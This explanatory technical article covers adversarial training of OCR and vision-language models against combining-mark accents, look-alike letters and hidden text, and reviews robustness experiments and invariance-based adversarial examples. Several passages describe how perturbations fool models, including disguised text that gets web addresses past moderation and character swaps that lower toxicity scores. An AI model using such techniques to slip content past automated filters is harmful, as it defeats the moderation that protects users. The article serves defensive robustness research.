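| NFC, then delete leftover marks | Encoded text in languages such as Spanish or Vietnamese | Some marks in languages such as Yoruba | Misleading accents on precomposed letters |
| Filter the image | Faint pixel changes by an attacker who doesn't know about the filter | Possibly real accents | Adaptive attackers, and probably bold marks |
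| Transform the image while reading | Hidden, tiny or rotated text, when some delay is tolerable | Time, and possibly small marks | Attackers who search against the whole system |

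## How is adversarial training done on a model that reads text?

Cleaning rules can't remove misleading accents from text in a language that needs its accents, and filters give way to attackers who know about them. Adversarial training tries to fix the model itself. Let x be a string, t the text the model should output for it, and P(x) the perturbation set, which here contains every string an attacker can make by adding up to five combining marks to x. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

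E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ max over x′ in P(x) of L(f_θ(R(x′)), t) ]

R(x′) is the rendered image and f_θ is the model. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the target t a low probability. The maximum inside the brackets is the loss on the most damaging marks for one string, and E averages it over the training text. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on only the clean images R(x).

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a realistic model, so developers alternate between searching for marks that greatly increase the loss and training on the marked image as if it were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this under certain smoothness conditions. If the search finds the worst marks, a weight change that lowers the loss on that one image also lowers the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss may stay high if the search misses those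 marks.

### One training step

Take the 20-character line "The tub leaked water", with the same 20 characters as its target.

1. A search program makes copies of the string with different marks inserted, and renders each copy.
2. The current model reads the images, and the program keeps the one with the highest loss.
3. The program works out how each weight affects the loss on that image and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it.
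4. Training moves to the next line and starts a new search, because the updated model has different weak points.

Developers can mix clean images into step 3 so that the model can still read normal text. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes this method for models that solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The method uses a weighted sum of the losses on clean and altered images, and randomly varies the strength of the alteration for each image.

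The loss depends on how the model produces its output. Tesseract uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), whose loss for a text t is −log p(t), where p(t) is the total probability of all the slice-by-slice sequences that become t after merging repeats and dropping blanks.

Suppose the target is "no" and the image has three slices. These invented probabilities show how a mark above the n could make it look like an h:

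| Slice | Clean image | Marked image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | n 0.8, blank 0.2 | h 0.6, n 0.2, blank 0.2 |
| 2 | blank 0.4, n 0.3, o 0.3 | blank 0.4, o 0.3, h 0.2, n 0.1 |
| 3 | o 0.9, blank 0.1 | o 0.9, blank 0.1 |

Five sequences give "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, blank-n-o, n-blank-o and n-o-blank. On the clean image, their probabilities add up to 0.80, so the loss is 0.23. On the marked image, they add up to 0.17, the loss rises to 1.78, and "ho" becomes the most likely reading, with probability 0.54. The training step then shifts probability from h back to n.

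TrOCR writes one token at a time, so its loss is a token cross-entropy, the sum of −log p(tᵢ | image, earlier tokens) over the tokens of the target. Training normally supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the program can compute the whole loss in one pass. When TrOCR reads on its own, it relies on the tokens it has already written, and an early mistake can lead it to spell out the wrong word. A search that uses the training loss may miss marks that would start such a chain of errors, because the loss is computed with the correct earlier tokens. Having the model write out its full answer for every candidate mark would catch them, but would be slower.

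### Why the search is hard

When the attacker controls pixels, the search is fairly easy because the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Ten steps are often enough for training.

An attacker can't add combining marks in small steps, because each mark is either present or absent. The pixel gradient may show that a darker patch above the "u" would increase the model's loss, but the attacker can only add one of the shapes in the font. A program could estimate the effect of each mark by multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the change the mark would make there and adding up the results. This takes little computation, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and turning white pixels black is a large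 change.

With 73 marks and 20 characters, one mark can be inserted in 1,460 ways, and five different insertions can be chosen in about 5.5 × 10¹³ ways, ignoring order. A model that read a thousand images a second would need roughly 1,700 years to test every combination for this one line. The evolutionary search that Boucher and colleagues used makes 352 evaluations, so it tries about one in every 150 billion combinations.

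Even this search is slow inside a training loop. One pass through 100,000 lines would take 35 million evaluations, or nearly ten hours at the same speed, and training usually needs many passes. Kumar and colleagues criticise existing OCR defences for their heavy computation, lower accuracy on clean images and weakness against new attacks.

The number of possible outputs is another difficulty. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), Song and Shmatikov doubted that adversarial training would carry over easily from image classification to OCR. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but an OCR model can output any string, which makes it hard to collect a comprehensive set of adversarial examples. Tesseract's alphabet of 110 characters allows about 7 × 10⁴⁰ strings of length 20.

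This doubt doesn't rule out the training step above, which only has to make the correct answer less likely and never has to list the wrong ones. But what the model learns may not carry over to other text. Tesseract's reading of a letter depends on the letters around it, so training it to read a marked "u" in "tub" may not help with the same mark in "rude". Training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible lines, and the model has to generalise to the rest.

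### Ways to search

Adding accents at random takes the least compute because it needs no search. It teaches the model that accents are common and often irrelevant, but it rarely produces the few combinations that reduce the model's accuracy most.

A greedy search adds one mark at a time, keeping the most damaging one at each step. Trying every insertion for each of five marks takes about 7,300 evaluations on the 20-character line. A faster version places a test mark on each of the 20 characters, including spaces, then tries all 73 marks at the position where the test mark did the most damage. This takes 93 evaluations per mark, or 465 for five. Greedy searches miss marks that are harmless alone but damaging together. An evolutionary search can find such combinations, but with 352 evaluations it finds them largely by luck.

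| Search for a 20-character line | Evaluations before the weight update | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five random marks | 0 | Rare, very damaging combinations |
| Evolutionary, 32 candidates and 10 rounds | 352 | Nearly all combinations |
| Worst position, then worst mark, five times | 465 | Marks that do harm only together, and many single insertions |
| Worst single insertion, five times | About 7,300 | Marks that do harm only together |
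| Every set of five | 5.5 × 10¹³ | Nothing within that set |
| Ten gradient steps on pixels | 10, each with a gradient | Bold marks |

To adversarially train models that read text, researchers have used gradient attacks on pixels. In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) used ten-step PGD to train three small models that read signs and other text in photographs. One used CTC, one wrote a character at a time, and one was a vision transformer that predicted all the characters at once. They trained the first two on altered images from the start. The vision transformer needed normal training first, which made the later adversarial training more stable and the model more accurate under attack.

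In *BusiNet*, Naparstek, Azulai and colleagues (2022) used PGD to train the detector, an earlier stage of OCR that finds where the words are on a page. They wanted it to cope with unfamiliar dirt and scanner noise, rather than with attackers. They reasoned that a detector that withstands the worst change of a given size must also withstand every smaller one. But the change PGD finds may not be the worst, and the reasoning doesn't cover larger changes.

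Accents usually lie far outside that budget. Shao and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 0.1 in their strongest training, while a black mark on white paper changes a pixel by at least ten times as much. Training on faint changes to every pixel might still help against a few bold marks, but the method doesn't guarantee it, and the CAPTCHA experiment gives reason to doubt it. The puzzles in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* also contained fake foreground patterns and shifted colour channels, which the gradient-based training didn't cover. One adversarially trained model scored 96.18% in training and 3.96% on these puzzles.

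A developer can also perturb the model's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes from the image, instead of the image itself. The gradient with respect to these features is easy to obtain, so the program can add a small harmful vector δ without rendering anything. This is fast, but δ may not correspond to any image that a font could produce. A real accent may also move the features further than the training allowed, so success against these perturbations is weak evidence that the model will handle real marks.

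### Which part to train

When OCR comes first and an ordinary language model second, the developer can retrain the OCR model alone. This needs no manual labelling because the program renders the training images from strings it already has. However, the transcription loss doesn't measure how much a mistake changes the meaning. Reading "not" as "now" can reverse an instruction, but it often raises the loss by about as much as a harmless mistake. The search for adversarial examples can account for meaning by scoring the answer of the whole chain, as Boucher and colleagues did in their attack. Updating the OCR model's weights from that answer is harder, because the OCR model passes on plain text and gradients can't flow back through it. The simplest solution is to search against the whole chain but update the OCR model using the transcription loss.

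Another option is to leave the OCR model unchanged and train the language model to handle OCR errors. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers that read transcripts of handwriting. Xu, Ding and colleagues compared clean texts with real transcripts to find which words OCR confuses, then created similar errors in clean training text. One of their three methods samples replacements from a table of these confusions. Another picks the words that matter most to the classifier, but replaces them only with entries from the table. The third trains a network to turn clean text into noisy text, because a single mistake can affect the whole phrase. In one Chinese example, OCR turned "The tortoise meditated" into "Jet black box".

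At each round of training, Xu, Ding and colleagues kept the noisy texts whose internal features differed most from those of the clean versions. They also penalised the classifier for giving different outputs on the noisy and clean versions. They argue that standard adversarial training is less suitable for this job because it looks for weak points in the classifier, not for mistakes that OCR tends to make. Their argument is sensible for natural errors, but an attacker who places combining marks would look for the unusual mistakes missing from the table.

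A visual translation model like that of Salesky and colleagues produces no intermediate text, so the developer can train it end to end. The developer searches for marks that damage the translation, then trains the model to produce the correct translation despite them, updating every weight between the pixels and the output. This trains the system on the task it will perform, but it requires translation pairs instead of plain text, and each of the 352 evaluations must run the entire translation model.

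For a neural encoder that reads code points, such as CANINE, the objective no longer includes the renderer. Searches therefore take less compute, but the marks are still discrete.

### LEAF

The closest experiment to this last kind of training used CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP's text encoder against small spelling changes with a method called LEAF. This encoder reads tokens, not code points, but LEAF's search changes individual characters and could also be used on CANINE.

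LEAF minimises

Σ over S of [ max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f_θ(S′)‖² ]

A copy of the text encoder is trained on sentences with at most k character edits. Its target for each one is the original encoder's embedding of the clean sentence, so the training needs no labels. Image generators and search tools built around the original encoder can also use the new one without retraining.

The search first puts a space at each of ρ random positions, either between letters or in place of one, and keeps the position where the embedding moves furthest from its target. It then tries ρ random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. With ρ = 50, this takes 100 evaluations per sentence, regardless of the sentence's length, so the program can process a whole batch of sentences together.

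Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LEAF with Charmer, an earlier attack that tries every position and then the whole alphabet at the most promising ones. They trained a small CLIP model once through the data with each attack, and then tested it on sorting news articles by topic while a strong version of Charmer changed one character:

| Attack used in training | Seconds per 128 sentences | Accuracy under attack |
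| --- | --- | --- |
| Charmer, 20 positions | 118 | 60.2% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15 | 60.2% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 3.2 | 59.8% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 1.8 | 58.3% |

The faster search gave almost the same protection. Full training made 30 passes over 80,000 captions, so at these speeds LEAF would spend about 17 hours searching and the strongest Charmer about 26 days. This is encouraging for models that read text, where search time is a large part of the problem. But LEAF trained against a single edit, and a weak search is much more likely to find a damaging single edit than a damaging set of five accents.

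Training on edits found by search improved accuracy under attack nearly twice as much as training on random edits. With ρ = 1, LEAF makes a random edit, and training a larger CLIP model this way raised its accuracy under attack by 9.9 points. With ρ = 50, the gain was 18.7 points, from 44.5% to about 63%, while accuracy on clean articles fell by less than a point. The trained model also did better than the others when the attacker could make up to five edits. In image search, with two edits to the query, it ranked the right picture first 40% of the time, up from 31%.

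Changing one letter can turn a word into a different word, so LEAF forbids edits that create new English words. Without this rule, training taught the encoder to give some different words the same embedding. This probably explains why its accuracy at matching photographs to object names fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5% after it. With the rule, the final model scored 72.6%.

The program enforces the rule by accepting an edit only if it leaves the sentence with fewer English words. This blocks changing "cat" to "car", since the count stays the same, but it still allows some edits that create new words. For example, replacing the space in "be in" with a "g" gives "begin", which passes because two words become one. The rule also works only for English, and a Spanish version would need a Spanish dictionary.

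The attacker in the news test didn't have to follow the rule, so some of the remaining errors may come from edits that changed the meaning for people too. In those cases, the model was arguably right to change its answer.

### With or without the mark?

For an OCR model, the developer has to decide how the model should transcribe a letter with an added mark. If the search for adversarial examples turns "tub" into "tüb", the target could be either spelling. Boucher and colleagues proposed adversarial training without specifying which to use, and their own tests used one standard for TrOCR and the other for people. They concluded that TrOCR neither removed the marks nor recognised them as accents, so training could teach it to do either.

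If the training target is always "tub", the model learns to ignore accents. This is useful for English comments, but it has the same effect as deleting the marks, so the model will also drop the accents from "año" and "résumé". If the target is "tüb", the model gets better at reading accents and loses no information. The next program then receives "tüb" and may not handle it correctly, but a developer can delete the accents at that point if the text is English and keep them if it is Spanish. This target also requires a standard way of storing each accented letter. Otherwise the loss would penalize the model for writing é as one code point instead of two, even though both look the same in the image.

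Mixing the two targets causes conflicts. Suppose the image of the single word "peña" appears 100 times in training. In 60 cases the text really was "peña", and in 40 the search added the tilde to "pena" and kept the old target. The loss is lowest when the model gives "peña" a probability of 60% and "pena" 40%. The model will then always output "peña" and get all 40 altered examples wrong, however long it trains. If the proportions were reversed, it would output "pena" even when the tilde was genuine. The model may be able to use context to tell the cases apart in a full sentence, but not when the word is a name on a form.

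Song and Shmatikov raised the general form of this problem in 2018. Nearly identical images of text can show words with unrelated meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", whereas work on image classification often assumes that nearly identical images belong to the same class. A small change to an image may therefore change the word it shows, and adversarial training would count an OCR model's correct reading of the new word as an error. This objection is harder to answer than the one about the number of possible outputs, because a more thorough search for changes that alter the model's reading is also more likely to find changes that alter the word.

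Neither target is right when the marks make the word illegible. Cao and colleagues tried to keep such cases out of ArmorOCR's synthetic training images by using a large vision-language model to filter out images with illegible text. They then removed the images that a smaller model could already read, leaving the difficult ones for training.

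## How much robustness has such training bought?

A fair test of adversarial training needs one attack to generate the training examples and a second against the trained model, because an attacker will look for that model's weaknesses, not those of the model it replaced. Boucher and colleagues proposed training on combining marks but carried out neither the training nor the second attack.

The most relevant experiments trained models on look-alike letters or on text hidden in pictures. None of them trained a model on combining marks and then searched for new marks that would fool it. Most tested on random replacements or a fixed set of images, so their scores measure how well training carries over to similar hard text. Withstanding an attacker who adapts is harder. The text encoder trained with LEAF was tested with a new search for attacks, but that search tried only spelling changes.

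### Look-alike letters

The oldest of these experiments is in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. Its attack program, VIPER, replaces each character in a text with probability p, picking the replacement at random from a list of similar characters. It uses no information from the model under attack.

The researchers made three such lists. For the first, a program draws every character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and finds the characters with the most similar pixel values. The second uses official Unicode names, so "latin small letter a with grave" counts as a neighbour of "a". The third gives each of the 52 English letters a single neighbour, the same letter with an accent above or below it. This list is the closest the experiment comes to combining marks.

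Six people tried to recover the original sentences. They got at least 93% of all characters right on average, even with 80% of the characters replaced. They recovered 75% of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the clean ones, so the accents made almost no difference. The clean sentences provide a baseline that the survey by Boucher and colleagues lacked.

The models lost up to 82% of their clean score. With 40% of the characters replaced, three part-of-speech taggers all fell below 60% of their clean score. Single accents lowered scores about as much as the more varied replacements from the second list, which people found harder to read.

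The researchers then tried three defences:

- For adversarial training, they used VIPER to replace 20% of the characters in the training text, drawing on the image-based list. Higher rates didn't seem to help.
- For visual embeddings, they gave the model the 576 numbers for each character in place of a learned vector.
- For rule-based recovery, a program swapped every unusual character for the standard letter or punctuation mark it most resembled.

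When half the characters were replaced using the name-based list, adversarial training raised the word-labelling score by about 12 points, measured as a percentage of the clean score. Visual embeddings alone slightly lowered the score, but combining them with adversarial training raised it by about 20 points. Presumably the visual information was of little use in training until the training text included altered letters. Even with both defences, a model that groups words into phrases scored below 60% of its clean score when 90% of the characters were replaced.

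Training on random characters that looked nothing like the originals also helped, though less. So some of the benefit comes from learning to interpret text without a few of its letters, and the rest from learning what letters look like.

On accented text, the rule restored scores almost to their level on clean text. It works much like deleting the accents and has the same drawback in languages that need them. It also slightly damaged ordinary English text, which contains some foreign words.

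The training and test lists also shared, on average, four or five of a character's 20 neighbours, so the models had already seen some of the test replacements. Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, avoided this by dividing the shared look-alikes between training and testing. They also asked three volunteers to pick out the characters that really looked alike, and trained only on those.

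Their classifier draws each character and passes the image through a small neural network. It withstood replacements better than an ordinary character-based model, and training on look-alikes improved it further without lowering accuracy on clean text. Accuracy on a set of Yelp reviews still dropped by up to 15%. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to test characters that people would also struggle to recognise, since the name-based list includes some letters that look nothing like the originals.

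Giving the model raw pixel values worked about as well as using the image network. Liu and colleagues suspect that the classifier memorised individual look-alikes, because each letter had at most 20. If so, it may do worse on replacements from a font or script it hasn't seen. As in the earlier experiment, the attack was random and was not adapted to the training.

*RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) is a Chinese language model whose pretraining included altered text. It receives information about each character's meaning, sound and appearance. It was trained with a contrastive objective, which rewards similar representations of a sentence and its altered version. It outperformed strong baselines on five Chinese tasks under three automatic attacks that didn't use the model's internals, with no drop in performance on clean text.

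It also did best at detecting toxic comments that people had disguised by hand. This result is more convincing, because people don't disguise insults by the same rules as the program that produced the training examples. But Chinese writers can disguise a word by its sound as well as its shape, so the result is little evidence of robustness to visual marks.

### ArmorOCR

The more recent experiments train vision-language models, which read text as part of a whole image. For ArmorOCR, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on 120,000 synthetic images of text meant to be readable for people but difficult for models. Some images blend words into AI-generated scenery, and others build letters out of lines or dots.

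Cao and colleagues call this text adversarial, but they selected the difficult images once, before training, and did not search for the images that would most mislead the model as training changed it.

The first of two training stages uses a teacher and a student that begin as identical copies of the model. The student receives only the original image. The teacher receives whichever resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed version a larger model reads best, along with the correct text and a description of how the program made the image.

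In one example, the letters "VR" are hidden in a landscape. The student writes a short analysis of the image and then an answer. At every step, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token from what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

For the tokens of the answer, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

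L = Σₖ p_T(k) · log [ p_T(k) / p_S(k) ]

Here p_T(k) and p_S(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token k. As an invented example, suppose the teacher gives "V" a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.05, and all other tokens are grouped together. The loss is then about 2.4. If training raises the student's probability to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.2. The analysis tokens use a related measure, which counts for more where the teacher is more confident than the student.

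The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model gives eight responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The tasks include finding a given piece of text, transcribing a marked area, finding and transcribing all the text, and answering a question about one piece of text. The reward for transcription is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer string, so reading "hire" as "fire" earns 0.75 despite the change in meaning.

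Cao and colleagues tested the model on AdvSpot, their own set of 383 images with 389 questions. They included a piece of text only if two people agreed on its position and wording. A response counted as correct if it contained the right text, even with other words around it. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after the first stage and to 57.1% after the second. The 95% confidence interval for the total gain is 22.1 to 32.8 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

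The average hides large differences between types of text:

| Type of text | Examples | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended into an AI-generated image | 35 | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Built from symbols | 35 | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Built from lines | 35 | 2.9% | 54.3% |
| Built from dots | 30 | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Covered by a pattern | 30 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Mirrored | 30 | 20.0% | 46.7% |
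| Handwritten | 30 | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Blurred or compressed afterwards | 30 | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Rotated | 35 | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| Badly photographed | 30 | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Low contrast | 35 | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Tiny | 35 | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Stylized letters | 30 | 30.0% | 26.7% |

Each of the three declines amounts to one example, so they don't show that the training made the model worse at these types, but the training clearly didn't help much either. The training images included all five types at the top of the table.

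Accented text isn't among the 13 types. The closest are probably text covered by a pattern, where accuracy rose by 40 points, and stylized letters, where it didn't rise, so it's hard to guess how ArmorOCR would read a word with five combining marks.

Training carried over to new variants of the patterns it covered. Cao and colleagues made 400 more images with different image generators, line and dot designs, and overlays, and had people check that they were readable. Accuracy on these images rose from 7.5% for the original model to 59.3% after training. A model trained on one set of patterns might therefore handle similar new ones, as long as nobody had chosen them to fool it.

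Results on other people's tests were less consistent. On SmuggleBench, which measures how much hidden text a model extracts, the average score rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model without this training, scored 18.4%. In the SmuggleBench category for text in AI-generated illusions, ArmorOCR scored 8.2%, compared with 82.9% in the similar AdvSpot category. The two tests score answers differently, which may explain part of this gap, but the high AdvSpot score is a poor guide to how well the model reads such text elsewhere.

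On AdvOCR, ArmorOCR's score rose from 21% to 56%, about the same as the 55% scored by VACoT, which transforms the image while answering. VACoT did much better on real images (62% against 44%), and ArmorOCR did better on synthetic ones (68% against 48%). ArmorOCR was also built on a larger model, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the method. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it took 0.8 seconds per AdvSpot question, while Thyme, another system that edits images as it answers, took 47.

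### What the teacher adds

Cao and colleagues also trained the original model on the same 50,000 first-stage images in the ordinary way, with the correct text as the target. Adversarial training makes this kind of update after each search. The ordinary training raised AdvSpot accuracy by 3 points, to 32.9%, compared with 46.8% for the full first stage. After both versions went through the same second stage, the gap was still 10 points.

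The transformed view accounted for most of the difference. When the teacher saw the original image, the correct text and the description, but not the transformed view, the student reached 34.7%. This suggests that hard images and correct labels may not be enough, and that showing a teacher the same text in an easier form helps.

For combining marks, the developer already has the easier form, which is the string without the marks. The developer could give the teacher the clean image and the student the marked one, much as in LEAF. Cao and colleagues didn't try this.

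*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar teacher for pictures containing text that people see when they squint. The broad light and dark areas form letters, while the fine detail shows something else, such as a bamboo forest at night. People use these pictures to get web addresses and advertising past automatic moderation.

The researchers collected 1,076 examples from a moderation system. They scored transcriptions by edit distance, with 100 for a perfect match. Six people scored 98.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3, although many of Astra's failures were statements that it couldn't read or view the image.

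Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a teacher that was given the original image, a copy at one-eighth scale, and the correct text. The training set had 5,905 prompts, more than half with synthetic images. The model's score rose from 26.5 to 88.6 with only the original image as input. Adding the smaller copy at inference, without training, gave 59.0. Ordinary training on the correct text gave 72.5, a much better result than in the ArmorOCR experiment.

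The small copy may not work by making the letters easier to see. When Peng and colleagues gave the teacher the correct text with a small copy of the wrong image, the student still reached 78.6, compared with 41.8 when the teacher had the correct text and no second image.

In 123 cases, the untrained student reported no text although there was some. At the point where the student had to choose, a teacher with only the correct text favoured the empty answer in 106 of them, while a teacher that also had the small copy did so in 5. Much of the gain may therefore come from teaching the student to stop reporting that an image is empty.

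How well the method works also depends on the model. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B's score from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B's only from 6.9 to 12.5, while ordinary training raised Ministral's to 48.1. The Ministral teacher often ignored the correct text. For instance, when given the name "Megan Kelley Hall" as the answer, it produced a description of a book and a list of authors.

Peng and colleagues also trained different parts of Qwen separately. Training only the language part gave a score of 29.3, barely above the original, while training only the vision encoder gave 71.1. For this kind of text, teaching the language model to correct the mistakes of an unchanged vision encoder would achieve very little. Accents may be different, because they leave most of each letter intact.

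### The cost to ordinary reading

Cao and colleagues report that ArmorOCR performed about as well as the original model on three general OCR tests, even though its training included no ordinary OCR data. These tests matter because a model that improves on hard text may get worse at reading normal documents.

Peng and colleagues found a small but real drop in performance, even though they had mixed ordinary documents into the training. On DocVQA, which asks questions about documents, the score fell from 95.9 to 93.0, so the points lost to errors rose by about 70%, from 4.1 to 7.0. The score on OCRBench, a broader reading test, fell from 879 to 833. One possible reason for the difference from ArmorOCR is the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change and was ten times as high in this experiment.

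Ordinary training on the correct text lowered the DocVQA score far more, to 64.7. The score fell even further, to 50.4, when Peng and colleagues froze the vision encoder and trained only the language part, so changes to the encoder don't explain the drop. How a model is trained can evidently matter as much as which part of it changes.

None of these figures covers adversarial training on pixels, which teaches a vision encoder to ignore any change within the perturbation budget. Accuracy would probably drop first on small or faint print, because two tiny letters can differ by about as much as the changes the encoder has learned to ignore. Object-recognition tests on photographs could miss this drop completely, so a developer would have to test the encoder on small print.

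### Would the gains survive a new attack?

An attacker who replaces characters at random wastes many of the changes. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, VIPER replaced 10% of the characters in toxic comments and lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of them. The researchers then listed 20 offensive words and found that 55% of the successful attacks had altered at least one. An attacker who changed only such words would need fewer replacements to have the same effect. One who could query the trained model would also learn which replacements still worked.

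The fixed image sets have the same limitation. The people who hid web addresses in the moderation images presumably kept whatever got past the systems of the time. If a platform adopted Peng and colleagues' model, the people hiding addresses would try something else.

Attackers might not have to try very hard to fool the trained model. When Peng and colleagues gave it only the copies at one-eighth scale, its score fell from 88.6 to 49.6, while the original model's score rose from 26.5 to 38.2. The text was still readable after shrinking, since the trained model scored 76.1 on blurrier copies of 40 by 40 pixels. These changes make hidden letters easier for people to see, and nobody had chosen them to fool the model.

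The missing experiment on combining marks would take fairly little compute. Boucher and colleagues could run their evolutionary search, unchanged, on an adversarially trained TrOCR. Making 500 adversarial examples at one budget takes about 176,000 evaluations, far fewer than the same search would use in one training pass through 100,000 lines. The search also uses no gradients, and Sun and colleagues describe gradient-free attacks as the standard way to expose defences that merely hide their gradients.

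The new attack should search longer than the one used in training, because the model may have learned to resist only the kinds of marks that a short search tends to find.

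## What is an invariance-based adversarial example, and why can robust training create one?

Such a search counts only marks that change the model's reading, so a model that gave the same answer to every input would get a perfect score. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show why a robustness test also has to look for a second kind of error, in which the model's answer stays the same even though the correct answer has changed.

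A later, more realistic example in the same paper is a classifier of handwritten digits that turns every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying the image. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and most pixels in a digit image lie near one end, so a change of less than about 0.5 usually disappears in the conversion. This makes the classifier very robust to faint noise. But an attacker can add grey strokes, just below the threshold, that make a 1 look like a 4 to people. The conversion erases the strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1. OCRopus converts pixels in the same way, which is why Song and Shmatikov's faint changes did not affect it, and it would presumably miss such strokes too.

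### Two definitions

The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, o(x) is the label a human oracle gives to x, and G(x) can be the model's final decision, its raw class scores or the output of any layer. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* with G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x). The attacker may change x by any amount to produce x*.

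To find such inputs, the researchers built a network that can run backwards, so that every list of output numbers corresponds to exactly one image. Only the first few numbers, one per class, determine the predicted class. They combined those numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary network.

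None of these networks had adversarial training, so it can't be the only cause of excessive invariance. The researchers blame the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards a model for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. If one feature separates the classes in the training data, the model can ignore all the others.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, narrows the definition to bounded changes and final decisions. In it, f is the classifier and O is the human oracle. O(x) is either a class or ⊥, a "garbage class" for inputs that people can't label. The paper's two definitions start from an input x that the model classifies correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y, and use a perturbation budget ε.

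A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an input x* such that

1. f(x*) ≠ f(x), and
2. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

In a standard adversarial example, a small change to the input changes the model's answer. This definition doesn't mention human judgment, but it assumes that people would give every input within the perturbation budget the original label.

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* such that

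1. f(x*) = f(x),
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, and
3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change to the input makes people choose a different valid label, but the model keeps its original answer. If the change could be any size, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker who starts with an 8 could replace it with any ordinary 3 that the model misreads as an 8.

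The requirement that O(x*) ≠ ⊥ excludes inputs that people can't label at all. Returning "tub" for an indecipherable scrawl is a different error and needs its own test. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that keep the model's label even though people can no longer label the input, and describes it as an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them.

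*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines "adversarial" more narrowly, so that a perturbation that changes the true label can't be adversarial at the original input. The difference depends partly on which image is the reference point, as the 2018 paper explains. Suppose someone alters a 3 into a 5 and the model still reads it as a 3. The altered image is an invariance-based example relative to the original 3, but a sensitivity-based one relative to a genuine 5 that the model reads correctly, because the true label is the same and the model's answer has changed. A standard robustness test searches only within a fixed budget of each test image, so it doesn't count this error if no genuine 5 in the test set is close enough.

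### Why one budget can't prevent both errors

For each input x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

This is the shortest distance an attacker has to move x before people read it as something else. One 3 in their experiments becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Suppose that 20 is the minimum for this image, and that someone can also thicken the strokes of the 3 by changing 40 pixels, which leaves it a 3. The second number is invented. If training makes the model fully robust around this image, the budget determines what happens to the two altered versions:

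| Training budget | The 5, 20 pixels away | The thicker 3, 40 pixels away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 pixels | Free to answer 5 | May misread it |
| 30 pixels | Must answer 3, which is wrong | May misread it |
| 40 pixels | Must answer 3, which is wrong | Must answer 3, which is right |

A model trained with a budget below 20 may still be too sensitive, since nothing in its training guarantees the right answer for the thicker 3. It could, however, happen to get both that image and the 5 right. A model that meets a budget above 20 is certain to get the 5 wrong.

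The conflict arises because pixel distance can be smaller for a change that alters the correct label than for one that preserves it. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Simple image distances fail this test. In the 2019 paper's example, removing the tennis ball from a photograph of a ball and a strawberry moves the image by 23.2 in L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Nearly invisible noise moves it by 24.3, so a perturbation budget large enough to allow the noise also allows the removal of the ball.

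The right budget also varies from one image to the next. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, so a single budget can be too small for one image and too large for another. A budget counted in combining marks would have the same weakness, because one tilde changes the Spanish word "pena" into "peña", while five accents can leave an English sentence readable.

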